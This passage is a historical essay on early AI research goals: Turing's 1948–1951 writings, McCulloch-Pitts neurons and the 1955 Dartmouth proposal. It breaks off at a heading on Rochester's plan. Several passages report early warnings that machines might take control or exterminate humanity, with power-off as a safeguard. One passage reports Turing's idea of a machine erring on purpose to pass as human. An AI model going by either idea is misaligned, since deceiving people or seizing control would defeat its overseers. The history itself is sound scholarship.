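# The early stated goals of AI research and later claims about general intelligence and superintelligence

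## Computers, brain models and the terms used here

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that require intelligence when people do them. The name first appeared in 1955 in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. The proposal requested funding for ten researchers to work together for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. People had already been working on thinking machines for some years under other names.

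*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) notes that some people now take the end point of AI research to be a machine far more intelligent than any human. Several AI companies have also made general intelligence their stated goal. Did the founders of the field aim for this too, and did they expect to get there by copying brains? Both questions are easy to get wrong, because the vocabulary has changed since 1955 and "copying the brain" can mean at least two different projects.

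### Names for the goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, though writers disagree about how wide that range must be and how well the machine must perform. Human-level AI is an older name for much the same goal, with an adult human as the standard of comparison. By the usual definition, which Erler and Müller quote from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence is an intellect that performs far better than people in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom deliberately leaves open how anyone would build it.

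The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes systems like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. Bostrom calls such systems domain-specific superintelligences. A researcher in the 1950s who expected a computer to win at chess was therefore not necessarily expecting AGI. AI's founders did not use the term AGI, so readers have to infer what the founders expected from the abilities they listed and from whether they treated the human level as an end point.

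### The universal machine

Until the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a clerk who did calculations by a fixed method. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) described a machine to show what such a clerk could calculate in principle. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares. At each step, it reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the machine's current condition determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next.

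Turing's first example prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end, and it needs four conditions:

1. Print 0, move right, go to condition 2.
2. Move right, go to condition 3.
3. Print 1, move right, go to condition 4.
4. Move right, go back to condition 1.

(The blank squares in between leave room for rough notes, which this machine does not need.)

A list of rules like this is itself a string of symbols, and Turing gave a code that turns the four lines above into a single 47-digit number. Using this code, he showed how to design a universal machine. If someone writes the coded rules of any other machine at the start of the universal machine's tape, it prints whatever the other machine would have printed. A user can therefore change the task by changing the tape, without building another machine.

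To give a new job to the first large electronic calculators, such as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1944, and the American ENIAC of 1945, operators had to reset plugs and switches. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, the first working general-purpose computer of this kind was the Manchester "Baby", which ran a program of seventeen instructions on 21 June 1948. Cambridge had its EDSAC in 1949, and in 1952 IBM introduced the 701, its first mass-produced stored-program computer. The encyclopedia traces the stored program back to Turing's 1936 paper, but Haigh (2013), a historian of computing, reports that historians date the concept to 1945 and complains that nobody has ever defined it properly. The disagreement matters little for the history of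 AI, because either way the universal machine was an idea on paper in 1936, and by 1951 a laboratory could buy a computer that was universal except for its limited memory.

A universal machine can carry out any procedure that somebody can write down, so if such a procedure produces intelligent behaviour, a big and fast enough computer can run it. This doesn't establish that intelligence comes down to such a procedure, which the Dartmouth group put forward as a conjecture. McCarthy and colleagues thought that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the larger obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write the programs.

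### Model neurons

The other half of the background is a theory of the brain. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five simplifying assumptions about neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses (the junctions where other neurons act on it) receive a signal at about the same moment. The only significant delay is at the synapse, so the model can treat time as a series of steps. A single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing. The connections between neurons never change.

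One can build logic out of such parts. Suppose that neuron C fires only when at least two of its synapses are active at once, and that neurons A and B each have one synapse on it.

| A fires at step 1 | B fires at step 1 | Active synapses on C | C at step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 0 | silent |
| yes | no | 1 | silent |
| no | yes | 1 | silent |
| yes | yes | 2 | fires |

C fires exactly when A and B have both just fired, which makes it an AND gate. If A and B each have two synapses on C, it becomes an OR gate. If A keeps its two but B's are inhibitory, C computes "A and not B".

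McCulloch and Pitts proved that these gates, together with simple delay, are enough to describe any net without loops. They also proved a converse, that for nearly any logical condition on recent inputs there is a net that fires when the condition holds. The exception is a condition that is true when all the inputs have been silent, since nothing would then set the net off. Their example is an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment and is then removed leaves a sensation of heat, while one that stays feels only cold. They wrote this as two logical formulas and constructed a net to match. They added that a net with a tape attached can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

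So by 1943 the same logic seemed to describe both brains and computing machines. If anything, the paper is evidence against the idea that the people who took this up meant to build copies of brains. McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning changes real nerve cells, and they said that a formally equivalent net does not factually explain what happens in a living one. They also showed that indefinitely many different nets produce the same behaviour. An engineer who only wants the behaviour can therefore use a different net from the brain's, or a program with no neurons in it. But someone who wants to reproduce a particular brain cannot work out its wiring from its owner's behaviour alone.

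Loose talk about brains was common, so a 1950 writer's use of the word for a machine is weak evidence of a plan to imitate one. Haigh recounts in *Conjoined Twins*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, that John von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC computer borrowed the word "neurons" for its logic elements and "organs" for its larger parts, and that the first popular book on computers, by Edmund Berkeley, was titled *Giant Brains*. Berkeley thought that any machine that handled information flexibly enough was already thinking. Von Neumann avoided calling computers brains, and in the unfinished lectures of his last years he argued that real neurons combine digital and analog operation and so are not equivalent to switches.

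### Cybernetics and automata studies

Before 1955, most of this work was called cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener made famous with a 1948 book. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system detects the difference between its current state and its goal and acts to reduce it. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, place the first wave of cybernetics around ten conferences that the Macy Foundation sponsored from 1946 to 1953. Participants, who included anthropologists and sociologists as well as engineers, repeatedly discussed how brains compare with computers and whether machines can learn from their surroundings.

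A second name was "automata studies", which McCarthy and Shannon used as the title of a 1956 volume of papers. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that Shannon had insisted on a modest title, which excluded any phrase that hinted at machine intelligence. The title is therefore a poor guide to what the contributors hoped for. In March 1955, a radio engineers' convention in New York held a symposium with a more explicit title, which History of Information lists as *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain*. McCulloch and Rochester were on the panel, and Rochester signed the Dartmouth proposal five months later.

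In his review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided. He also held that the key idea of programming computers instead of building special machines was first emphasized publicly at Dartmouth, and that neither Wiener nor McCulloch nor even von Neumann had thought in those terms. He was recalling, decades later, a quarrel in which he had taken a side. But his account is more believable because he conceded that Turing had made the point in print in 1950, and that his own earlier work had not assumed programmable computers either.

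### Five routes to a thinking machine

In the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good divided the field into two approaches. Researchers could imitate the physiology of the brain to some extent, or they could analyse the activities that people call intelligent and reproduce them on any suitable machine. He said that most of the work so far had taken the second approach. His division is sound but a little coarse for comparing documents across seventy years, and dividing the field into five routes is more useful.

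| Route | What the builder does | What the builder must understand first | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming tasks | Works out a method for a task and writes it as a program, whether or not people do it that way | The task | Christopher Strachey's draughts program, running in Manchester by 1952 |
| Cognitive simulation | Writes programs that follow the steps of human thinking, without modelling neurons | How people reason | The programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon |
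| Brain-inspired design | Borrows general principles from the nervous system | Which of the brain's features matter | Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network of artificial neurons from the late 1950s |
| Training on data | Sets up a system that adjusts itself on examples until it performs well | How to make learning work, and how to score it | Today's large neural networks |
| Whole brain emulation | Scans one particular brain in detail and runs a working copy on a computer | What the parts do and how they connect | No human brain so far |

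The first four count as direct construction, since none of them copies a particular brain. They also overlap. Rosenblatt, for example, took his design from the brain and then trained it. According to Good, he wanted a machine to tell shapes apart without precise programming and without the designer first understanding what distinguishes them. Haigh calls today's reliance on networks that train themselves on large data sets a profound break with earlier AI. That is a fair description of what most researchers did, but the idea of training networks already existed in the 1950s.

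The distinction between brain-inspired design and emulation causes the most trouble, because people call both of them copying the brain. Good lists fifteen properties of the cortex or of the person that might or might not be worth imitating, including the number of neurons, the inhibitory connections, the local randomness of the wiring, the capacity for pain and pleasure, and the fact that people can be psychoanalysed. A designer who wants to borrow the brain's principles needs some idea of which of these properties intelligence depends on.

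Emulation is meant to avoid the question by copying everything, down to some level of detail. Its builders would still need a good deal of neuroscience, such as what a neuron does and how fine a scan must be, but they would not need a theory of intelligence. Good wrote in 1959 that it may be possible to copy the structure of the brain "without understanding it", though he was discussing brains in general and did not propose scanning a particular person's brain.

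### Four kinds of statement

The old documents also mix different kinds of claims, sometimes in one paragraph. A conjecture is a claim about what is possible, with no date or plan. The Dartmouth proposal contains a famous one, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The next sentence states a research aim, which is to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. Someone could hold either the conjecture or the aim without the other.

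Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which from 1959 gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. His estimate assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. A page later, he warned that once machines take over the problems of science and technology, the outcome could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

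Each kind of statement has to be judged by different evidence. Good's artificial brain did not exist by 1989, which counts against his timing but has no bearing on whether the Dartmouth conjecture is true. A warning shows that its author took an outcome seriously, but it doesn't show that a field was working towards that outcome.

The documents that bear most directly on what the founders wanted, and on what became of it, are these:

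- 1948–1951: Alan Turing's papers and talks on machine intelligence
- 1955: McCarthy and colleagues' Dartmouth proposal
- 1957–1970: dated forecasts by Simon, Newell and other leading researchers
- 1959 and 1965: Good's lecture on perceptrons and his later paper on an "ultraintelligent machine"
- 1973: James Lighthill's critical report on AI research in Britain
- 1990s–2026: the writings that brought general intelligence back as a goal, the case for whole brain emulation, and the aims that AI companies publish

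## Turing's papers of 1948 to 1951

After the war, Alan Turing returned to the universal machine he had described in 1936 and asked whether such a machine could be intelligent. *Intelligent Machinery* (Turing, 1948) set out a research plan for the National Physical Laboratory, the British government laboratory where he had been designing a computer. He published a paper on the same subject in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. In a talk in Manchester in about 1951, he told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage. Only the 1950 paper was in print when McCarthy and colleagues wrote the Dartmouth proposal, so it has a stronger claim than the other two texts to be a founding document.

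### Cars that walk on legs

In his 1948 report, Turing considered whether machinery can show intelligent behaviour. One of his reasons for thinking it can was that engineers could already imitate any small part of a man, as a microphone imitates the ear and a television camera the eye. They could also make fairly accurate electrical models of nerves, but he saw very little point in it, comparing it to putting a lot of work into cars that walk on legs when wheels already do the job. He thought electronic circuits had the essential properties of nerves, since they can carry information from place to place and store it. He granted that nerves are more compact, last longer and use less energy, but he thought the greater speed of circuits might be enough to outweigh these advantages.

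Turing was interested in how the brain works and wanted a machine to do what it does, but he did not much care whether the machine had the same parts. In 1946 he wrote to the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby that models of the brain's action interested him more than the practical uses of computing. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes the same letter on how the brain may change its circuits by growing new nerve fibres. Turing proposed to model this by letting the computer's stored data change while its wiring stayed the same.

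Turing also considered a more literal plan, to replace every part of a man with machinery. This did not involve scanning a brain or copying a particular person, so it was not an early version of whole brain emulation, though it is sometimes taken for one. The machine would have cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and some sort of electronic brain, and it would have to roam the countryside to learn, at some danger to the public. Even then it would know nothing of food, sex or sport. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) point out in *Turing's First Imitation Game* that he settled for a brain without a body, with organs of sight, speech and hearing at most.

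Such a brain needed something to do, and Turing suggested five fields:

- games, such as chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker
- learning languages
- translating languages
- cryptography
- mathematics

Turing thought games and cryptography suited a machine with little contact with the outside world. Of the five fields on his list, he thought learning a language would be the most impressive because it is the most human, but it seemed to depend too much on senses and on moving about. The list was a set of places to start rather than a definition of the goal, and the 1950 paper makes it hard to believe that Turing wanted a machine that was good at only a few tasks.

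### Pleasure, pain and an unfinished table

Turing also proposed in 1948 to start with a machine that has no particular purpose and train it. He called such machines "unorganised", and thought that an infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, was one of them. His simplest kind is a net of identical units, wired together more or less at random and kept in step by a clock. Each unit has two inputs, and outputs 0 if both were 1 a moment before and 1 otherwise. In a second kind, each connection contains a small switching arrangement, so that a trainer can open some paths and close others without rewiring the net.

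Turing used a different design for reward and punishment, with randomness in the rules instead of the wiring. The machine has a table of what to do in each situation, but some entries are blank. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it fills in a random choice, marks it as tentative and acts on it. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent.

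Suppose that a machine of this sort sees either a red or a green light and must answer "stop" or "go". The teacher wants it to stop at red and go at green. One course of training might run like this:

| Step | Light | Random choice | Teacher's signal | Permanent entries afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | red | go | pain | none |
| 2 | red | stop | pleasure | red: stop |
| 3 | green | stop | pain | red: stop |
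| 4 | green | go | pleasure | red: stop; green: go |

The machine now behaves correctly, although nobody has written the rule into it. But the timing of the signals matters. If the teacher had waited until the machine had stopped at red and then at green, the pain signal would have erased both entries, including the right one. With ten different lights, a teacher who responds to every choice needs about 20 signals on average, since each guess has an even chance of being right. A teacher who responds only after a run through all ten needs about 1,024 runs, because all ten guesses must be right at once.

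Turing tried the method with pencil and paper and trained one machine until it was universal in the sense of his 1936 paper. He found the process a little disappointing because it was unlike teaching a child. He had applied the pain signal continuously for a long time and studied thousands of the machine's moves to work out its internal situations. The experiment shows that such signals can organise a machine when the trainer studies it this closely, but it is weak evidence that the method would scale.

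As Temtsin and Bartneck explain, Turing thought that intelligence requires initiative as well as discipline, his term for training to obey rules. He connected initiative with search, as in problems that ask for a number with a given property. A machine can try every possibility in turn, but he expected that to succeed only in the simplest cases. He suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of search of various kinds, an idea that Newell and Simon later made central to their programs.

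### The imitation game

The 1948 report ends with a small chess experiment. A and C are rather poor players, and B operates a "paper machine" by working through the rules of a chess program by hand. C plays from another room against either A or the paper machine, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had done something like this himself. Temtsin and Bartneck think he chose poor players because they rely more on search and less on recognising positions than stronger players do, and so play more like the machine. On their reading, the game also tests how machine-like a person becomes under such conditions. This is plausible, but Turing did not give this reason for choosing poor players.

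In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced chess with conversation. In the original game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator's questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He offered this as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, and the machine has to pass for human.

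The typewriter and the separate rooms prevent the interrogator from judging by appearance or voice, and the questions can be about nearly anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, though the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he said that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise identify it as a machine.

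Turing knew that his test was lopsided. A machine might fail it while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection a very strong one, but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine does pass. Passing is therefore good evidence of intelligence, while failing is not much evidence of anything. Because the test concerns only behaviour, the machine's construction is irrelevant, so long as it is a digital computer. To people who were impressed that brains and computers both run on electricity, Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage's planned nineteenth-century computer was entirely mechanical, and that it is better to look for similarities of mathematical function.

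Scholars dispute how literally Turing meant the test. Gonçalves argues that it was a thought experiment. The players change from one passage to the next, and Turing never stated how many interrogators a proper trial would need. He was also writing during a local dispute about minds and machines, which had taken up two sessions of a Manchester University seminar in late 1949. In *Turing Sources*, his biographer Hodges describes the minutes of a Manchester discussion that helped prompt the paper. The phrase "neural networks" already appears in those minutes. So Turing was probably trying mainly to change what people were willing to call thinking. But he also made a testable forecast that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.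 He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

Turing's forecast was much narrower than his hopes. A machine could fool three interrogators in ten for five minutes without being able to do everything that people can do. On the last page of the paper, Turing hoped, without giving a date, that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". That goal excludes physical skills but is otherwise close to what people now mean by artificial general intelligence.

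### A thousand million digits

The figure of 10^9 is in binary digits, or bits, and equals 125 megabytes. Turing started from other people's estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and favored the lower end. He supposed that only a very small part of this capacity is used for the higher kinds of thinking, and that most of the rest holds visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the game took more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind man. He put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at twice that.

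Turing guessed what fraction of the brain matters and applied that guess to estimates of storage capacity that differ by a factor of 100,000. His figure covers only storage, whereas later writers on brain emulation have mostly tried to estimate how much computation the brain does. Turing was not worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He counted this as a margin to cover inefficiencies.

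The Manchester computer that he was using had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, so his target was some 6,000 times larger. He thought that 10^7 was practicable with the techniques of the day. What worried him was who would write the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people at that rate might finish in fifty years if nothing went into the waste-paper basket. The sum is right:

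60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years = 1,095,000,000 digits

The sixty workers would produce just over 10^9 bits in total if Turing's "digits" are binary and they work every day. With a five-day week the total falls to about 780 million, but the difference hardly matters for such a rough estimate. The larger assumption is that people would have to write out the whole store by hand. Turing made this assumption in order to reject it, since he next remarked that some faster method seemed desirable.

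### The child machine

Turing's faster method was education. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its schooling and its other experience, so a programmer could write a program that simulates a child's mind and have somebody teach it. He hoped the program would be easy to write because a child's brain is like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

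Turing did not expect anyone to build a good child machine at the first attempt, so he suggested building one, seeing how well it learned, changing it and trying again. He compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He thought the process should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can see why a machine is weak can often think of a change that would help.

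"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) returns to rewards and punishments and describes a limit that Turing had not spelled out in 1948. If a teacher can communicate only through these signals, the pupil receives at most one bit of information from each. At one signal a second, without pause, it would take almost 32 years to convey 10^9 bits. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. He also considered building a system of logic into the child machine. In his example, the machine has stored as facts that everything the teacher says is true and that the teacher has said "Do your homework now". It infers that it should do its homework, and it is built so that this conclusion makes it start.

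Turing left open how much to build into the child machine and how much to teach it, and he was also unsure what to teach first. One could start with something abstract like chess, or buy the best sense organs available and teach the machine English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought both should be tried. Of the routes to a thinking machine described earlier, the child machine relies mostly on training, with some programming at the start and loose inspiration from the brain. It differs greatly from today's neural networks, which learn from huge collections of examples, whereas Turing imagined a teacher instructing a single machine.

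Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, which would no longer be possible with a learning machine. Turing did not treat this as a danger. He used it to answer the objection, which goes back to Ada Lovelace's notes on Babbage's machine, that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do.

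### Machines in control

In the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued again that a machine could learn from experience and come close to the behaviour of a human mind. He then considered what would follow if people could build such machines. Intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but he thought this fear was probably mistaken, since people would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as feared in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian satire about a country that destroyed its machines to keep them from evolving into its masters.

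Turing expected machines to surpass humans soon because they would not die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. The first reason has some force. A person spends decades learning and then dies, and the next one has to start again, while a machine could keep adding to what it knew. The second is weaker, because people also sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and they have books. Together the two reasons make it believable that machines would come to know more than any one person, but they don't explain why machines would surpass humanity as a whole, or do so soon.

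Turing gave even less support for the step from greater intelligence to control. He did not say what the machines would control, how they would gain control or why they would want it. Greater intelligence doesn't bring power by itself, so he would have needed a further premise, which he did not give in the talk. One such premise is that people would hand over more and more decisions because the machines made better ones.

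Turing (1950) noted that machines had a thousandfold advantage in speed and wrote that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He thought this would be possible in the near future. He also compared minds to atomic piles. In a pile below the critical size, a disturbance dies away, and in most minds an idea produces less than one further idea. In a few "supercritical" minds, an idea sets off a whole theory, and Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. These ideas look like the beginnings of an account of how machines could surpass people, but Turing never combined them. He treated the speed only as a safety margin, and the supercritical machine was meant to match the liveliest human minds. The argument that machines would design better machines, and so set off an intelligence explosion, came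 from Good in 1965.

"Not long" in the talk is measured from when machine thinking gets going, and Turing gave no date for that. In a BBC broadcast of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that if the danger of machines surpassing people came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. He also imagined people keeping the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments. His claim about control was therefore a warning, and he did not present it as the purpose of the research.

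Turing was not yet sure that thinking machines would arrive. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints, he wrote that a suitably enlarged computer could in principle calculate samples of the behaviour of any mechanism made of neurons, so long as neurons follow rules of probability that can be written down. This is close to the principle behind brain emulation. But he added that it might take more storage than anybody would ever have, or that people might have the storage and fail to find the program. The result would be "another species of the thinking genus" rather than a man.

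### What reached Dartmouth

The 1948 report was first printed in 1968, in a collection called *Cybernetics: Key Papers*. The talk was for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester, and no journal printed it until 1996. The Dartmouth group therefore cannot have read either in published form before 1955. Some of the ideas may have spread through conversation or letters. Gonçalves reports that Shannon visited Turing in October 1950, and has also found a postcard about the Manchester seminar of December 1949 that a participant sent to Warren McCulloch. Neither the visit nor the postcard proves that anyone in America heard about unorganised machines or a machine takeover.

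Shannon cited Turing's 1950 paper in *Mind* in 1953. His *Computers and Automata*, published that year, opens with *Erewhon*, whose chapters on machines he found "disturbingly prophetic". Turing had listed the same chapters in his 1950 bibliography. He had also written in that paper that people like to believe they are necessarily superior because then they are in no danger of losing their "commanding position", and that those who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. At least one signatory of the Dartmouth proposal had therefore met the idea that machines might displace people, whether or not he knew of the talk. Shannon and McCarthy also discussed the imitation game in their 1956 preface to *Automata Studies*, and objected that a machine could in principle pass it with a stored list of replies.

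McCarthy again acknowledged Turing's priority in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), but whether Turing influenced him is harder to establish. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy recalled that he hardly thought about using computers for AI until 1955, so if he read Turing's paper early, he took a while to absorb its main point. He traced his interest in AI to the Hixon Symposium of September 1948, a meeting in California on the brain and behaviour where speakers compared the brain with the computer.

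The 1950 paper is a founding document in that it came first and some of the founders knew it, but the evidence doesn't show that they were carrying out Turing's plan. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), the interviewer suggested that the symposium had interested McCarthy in using computers to imitate intelligence. McCarthy objected to the word "imitate". He said he wanted to make computers intelligent, and that intelligence was the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them.

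## The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 and the summer of 1956

McCarthy was less particular about words in 1955. His proposal with Minsky, Rochester and Shannon, dated 31 August, described machines that "simulate" intelligence. In it, Rochester reported that he had so far worked mostly on how the brain manages to be original.

Many readers know only part of *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. When AI Magazine reprinted it in 2006, the editors kept the joint proposal and the authors' short biographies but cut the rest of the 17-page typescript. The missing pages contain four research plans, one by each author, and almost everything the group wrote about which approach to use and how long the work might take.

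### The conjecture, phrase by phrase

McCarthy and colleagues asked for money for a study based on a conjecture about "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They supposed that each of these could "in principle be so precisely described" that somebody could build a machine to simulate it. They did not argue for the conjecture or claim to know that it was true.

The phrases "every aspect" and "any other feature" make the conjecture very broad. It includes features that psychologists have yet to notice, and one feature that resisted exact description would refute it. It claims that for each feature there is some machine that simulates it, which is weaker than claiming that one machine simulates them all. Separate devices for chess, translation and so on could satisfy it. However, a single universal computer can run the programs for all of these abilities, and knowing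 which ability to use when is arguably a feature of intelligence itself. Anyone who accepts this has to read the conjecture as implying that a general machine is possible, though not that anyone was about to build one.

The proposal's claim is about what is possible "in principle", so it doesn't depend on cost, time or the quality of existing computers. Even fifty years of failed programs would therefore be at most weak evidence against it.

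The conjecture depends mainly on the phrase "so precisely described". A universal machine can carry out any exact procedure, so the doubt is whether anyone can supply the procedure. It is also unclear what must be described. For a machine that plays draughts, a programmer could write down how to choose a good move, or only how the machine should adjust itself after winning or losing. A neural network trained on examples, whose learned skill nobody can put into words, fits the conjecture only if describing the learning method is enough. The proposal mentions learning first but does not specify which kind of description is needed. A complete scan of a brain would also be a precise description, though of an organ rather than a feature of intelligence, so the conjecture neither requires copying the brain nor excludes it.

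The Dartmouth proposal uses "simulate" in a computing sense. It states that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make an automatic calculator simulate that machine. Such a simulation has to do the same job. The proposal does not address whether the simulation understands anything, or whether it should follow the steps of human thought or only arrive at the same results. The sentence also does not mention doing better than the original.

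### Four aims and seven problems

The group's four aims were to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They therefore hoped to produce knowledge rather than a finished machine. They thought that a carefully selected group, working together for a summer, could make a significant advance on "one or more" of these aims, so an advance on language alone would have been enough. The notice for Dartmouth's *What Must Remain Human?* conference, which the college planned for October 2026 to mark the anniversary, reduces the founding question to whether machines can solve problems once reserved for human minds. That is roughly the third aim and leaves out the other three.

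The proposal then divides the subject into seven problems.

| Problem | What the authors asked or supposed | How far they thought the work had got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic computers | How to write programs that take full advantage of existing machines | Machines possibly too small and slow, but programming the larger obstacle |
| Language | Whether much of thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture | No precise formulation and no worked examples |
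| Neuron nets | How to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts | Much theory and experiment, with partial results |
| Size of a calculation | How to measure the efficiency of a calculation | Partial results by Shannon and McCarthy |
| Self-improvement | How a machine might improve itself | Some schemes worth further study |
| Abstractions | What kinds there are, and how a machine could form them from sensory and other data | Some types clearly defined, others less so |
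| Randomness and creativity | Whether creative thinking is competent thinking plus some guided randomness | An attractive but clearly incomplete conjecture |

Only the third problem is about modelling nerve cells. The fourth is about measuring how much work a calculation takes. If a machine can check the answers to a problem, an obvious way to solve it is to try all possible answers in order. Suppose the answer is a correct setting of 20 switches. There are about a million settings, so a machine that checks a million a second finishes in about a second. With 60 switches, the same machine would need more than 36,000 years. The proposal therefore called for a theory that would use a measure of work to exclude such methods.

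The most obvious place to look for superintelligence in the Dartmouth proposal is its fifth problem, self-improvement. In three sentences, the proposal says that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things best described as self-improvement, that some existing schemes for this deserved further study, and that the question could probably be studied abstractly too. It treats self-improvement as something an intelligent machine does, much as people practise and learn, and does not discuss how far it could go or whether each improvement would make the next one easier. None of the four proposers made self-improvement the subject of his own research plan, though McCarthy came close.

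### Three of the four plans

Shannon warned that he might not be able to stay for the full two months, and offered two topics. One was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. Suppose a relay gives the wrong output once in a hundred operations. If three such relays fail independently and another device takes their majority output, the result is wrong only when at least two fail together, about once in 3,400 operations. That device can fail too, which makes the real problem harder. Shannon wanted to know how much redundancy such a machine needs, a problem similar to the one he had solved for sending messages over a noisy line.

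His other topic was "matched environments". Even the human brain, he wrote, adapts first to the simpler aspects of its surroundings and builds up to the more complex ones. He therefore proposed to design a series of theoretical environments and a "brain model" that could adapt to each. The first environments would be simple and indifferent to the machine, and later ones would lead by easy stages towards proving theorems, writing music and playing chess. He emphasized describing the environments mathematically and did not say that the brain models would contain neurons.

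Minsky began with a machine that learns by trial and error from signals of success and failure, rather like the ones Turing had trained on paper. He thought such machines were not difficult to design but would learn painfully slowly in a complicated environment. To do better, a machine would have to form abstractions of what it senses and what it does, and connect the two. A machine that has to get through a closed door, for example, needs one concept that covers many views of an open door and another that covers many ways of pushing. If it has learned to expect that pushing a closed door will open it, it can try the plan internally before it moves. Minsky expected such a machine to build an abstract model of its surroundings. Its experiments in the real world would then look rather clever, and an observer would have to call its behaviour "imaginative".

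Minsky hoped to have a model of such a machine by the summer of 1956, "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer". Hertog (2026), in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, attributes this sentence to McCarthy and presents it as evidence of his confidence that he could build an intelligent machine. That makes the proposal look much rasher than it was, because Minsky hoped only that one of his own designs would be nearly ready to program.

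McCarthy also doubted that trial and error would lead very far if a machine applied it directly to its senses and movements. People apply it at a higher level, he thought, by forming conjectures in language and testing them. He listed four properties that English has and no formal language yet had:

- Arguments in English, with some informal mathematics, can be concise.
- A speaker can define any other language in English and then use it where it is appropriate.
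- Speakers can refer to themselves and to their own progress on a problem.
- English, fully formulated, would contain rules for making conjectures as well as rules of proof.

Existing logical languages were either lists of instructions for a computer or formalizations of parts of mathematics, and nobody had tried to make proofs in them as short as informal ones. McCarthy, whose plan involved no neurons, wanted an artificial language in which short English arguments would have short counterparts. It would include notions such as physical object and event, and he hoped to use it to program a machine to learn to play games well and do other tasks. The plan also touches on self-improvement, since a machine that can make statements about its own progress has at least some of what it needs to change its methods.

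### Rochester's two routes

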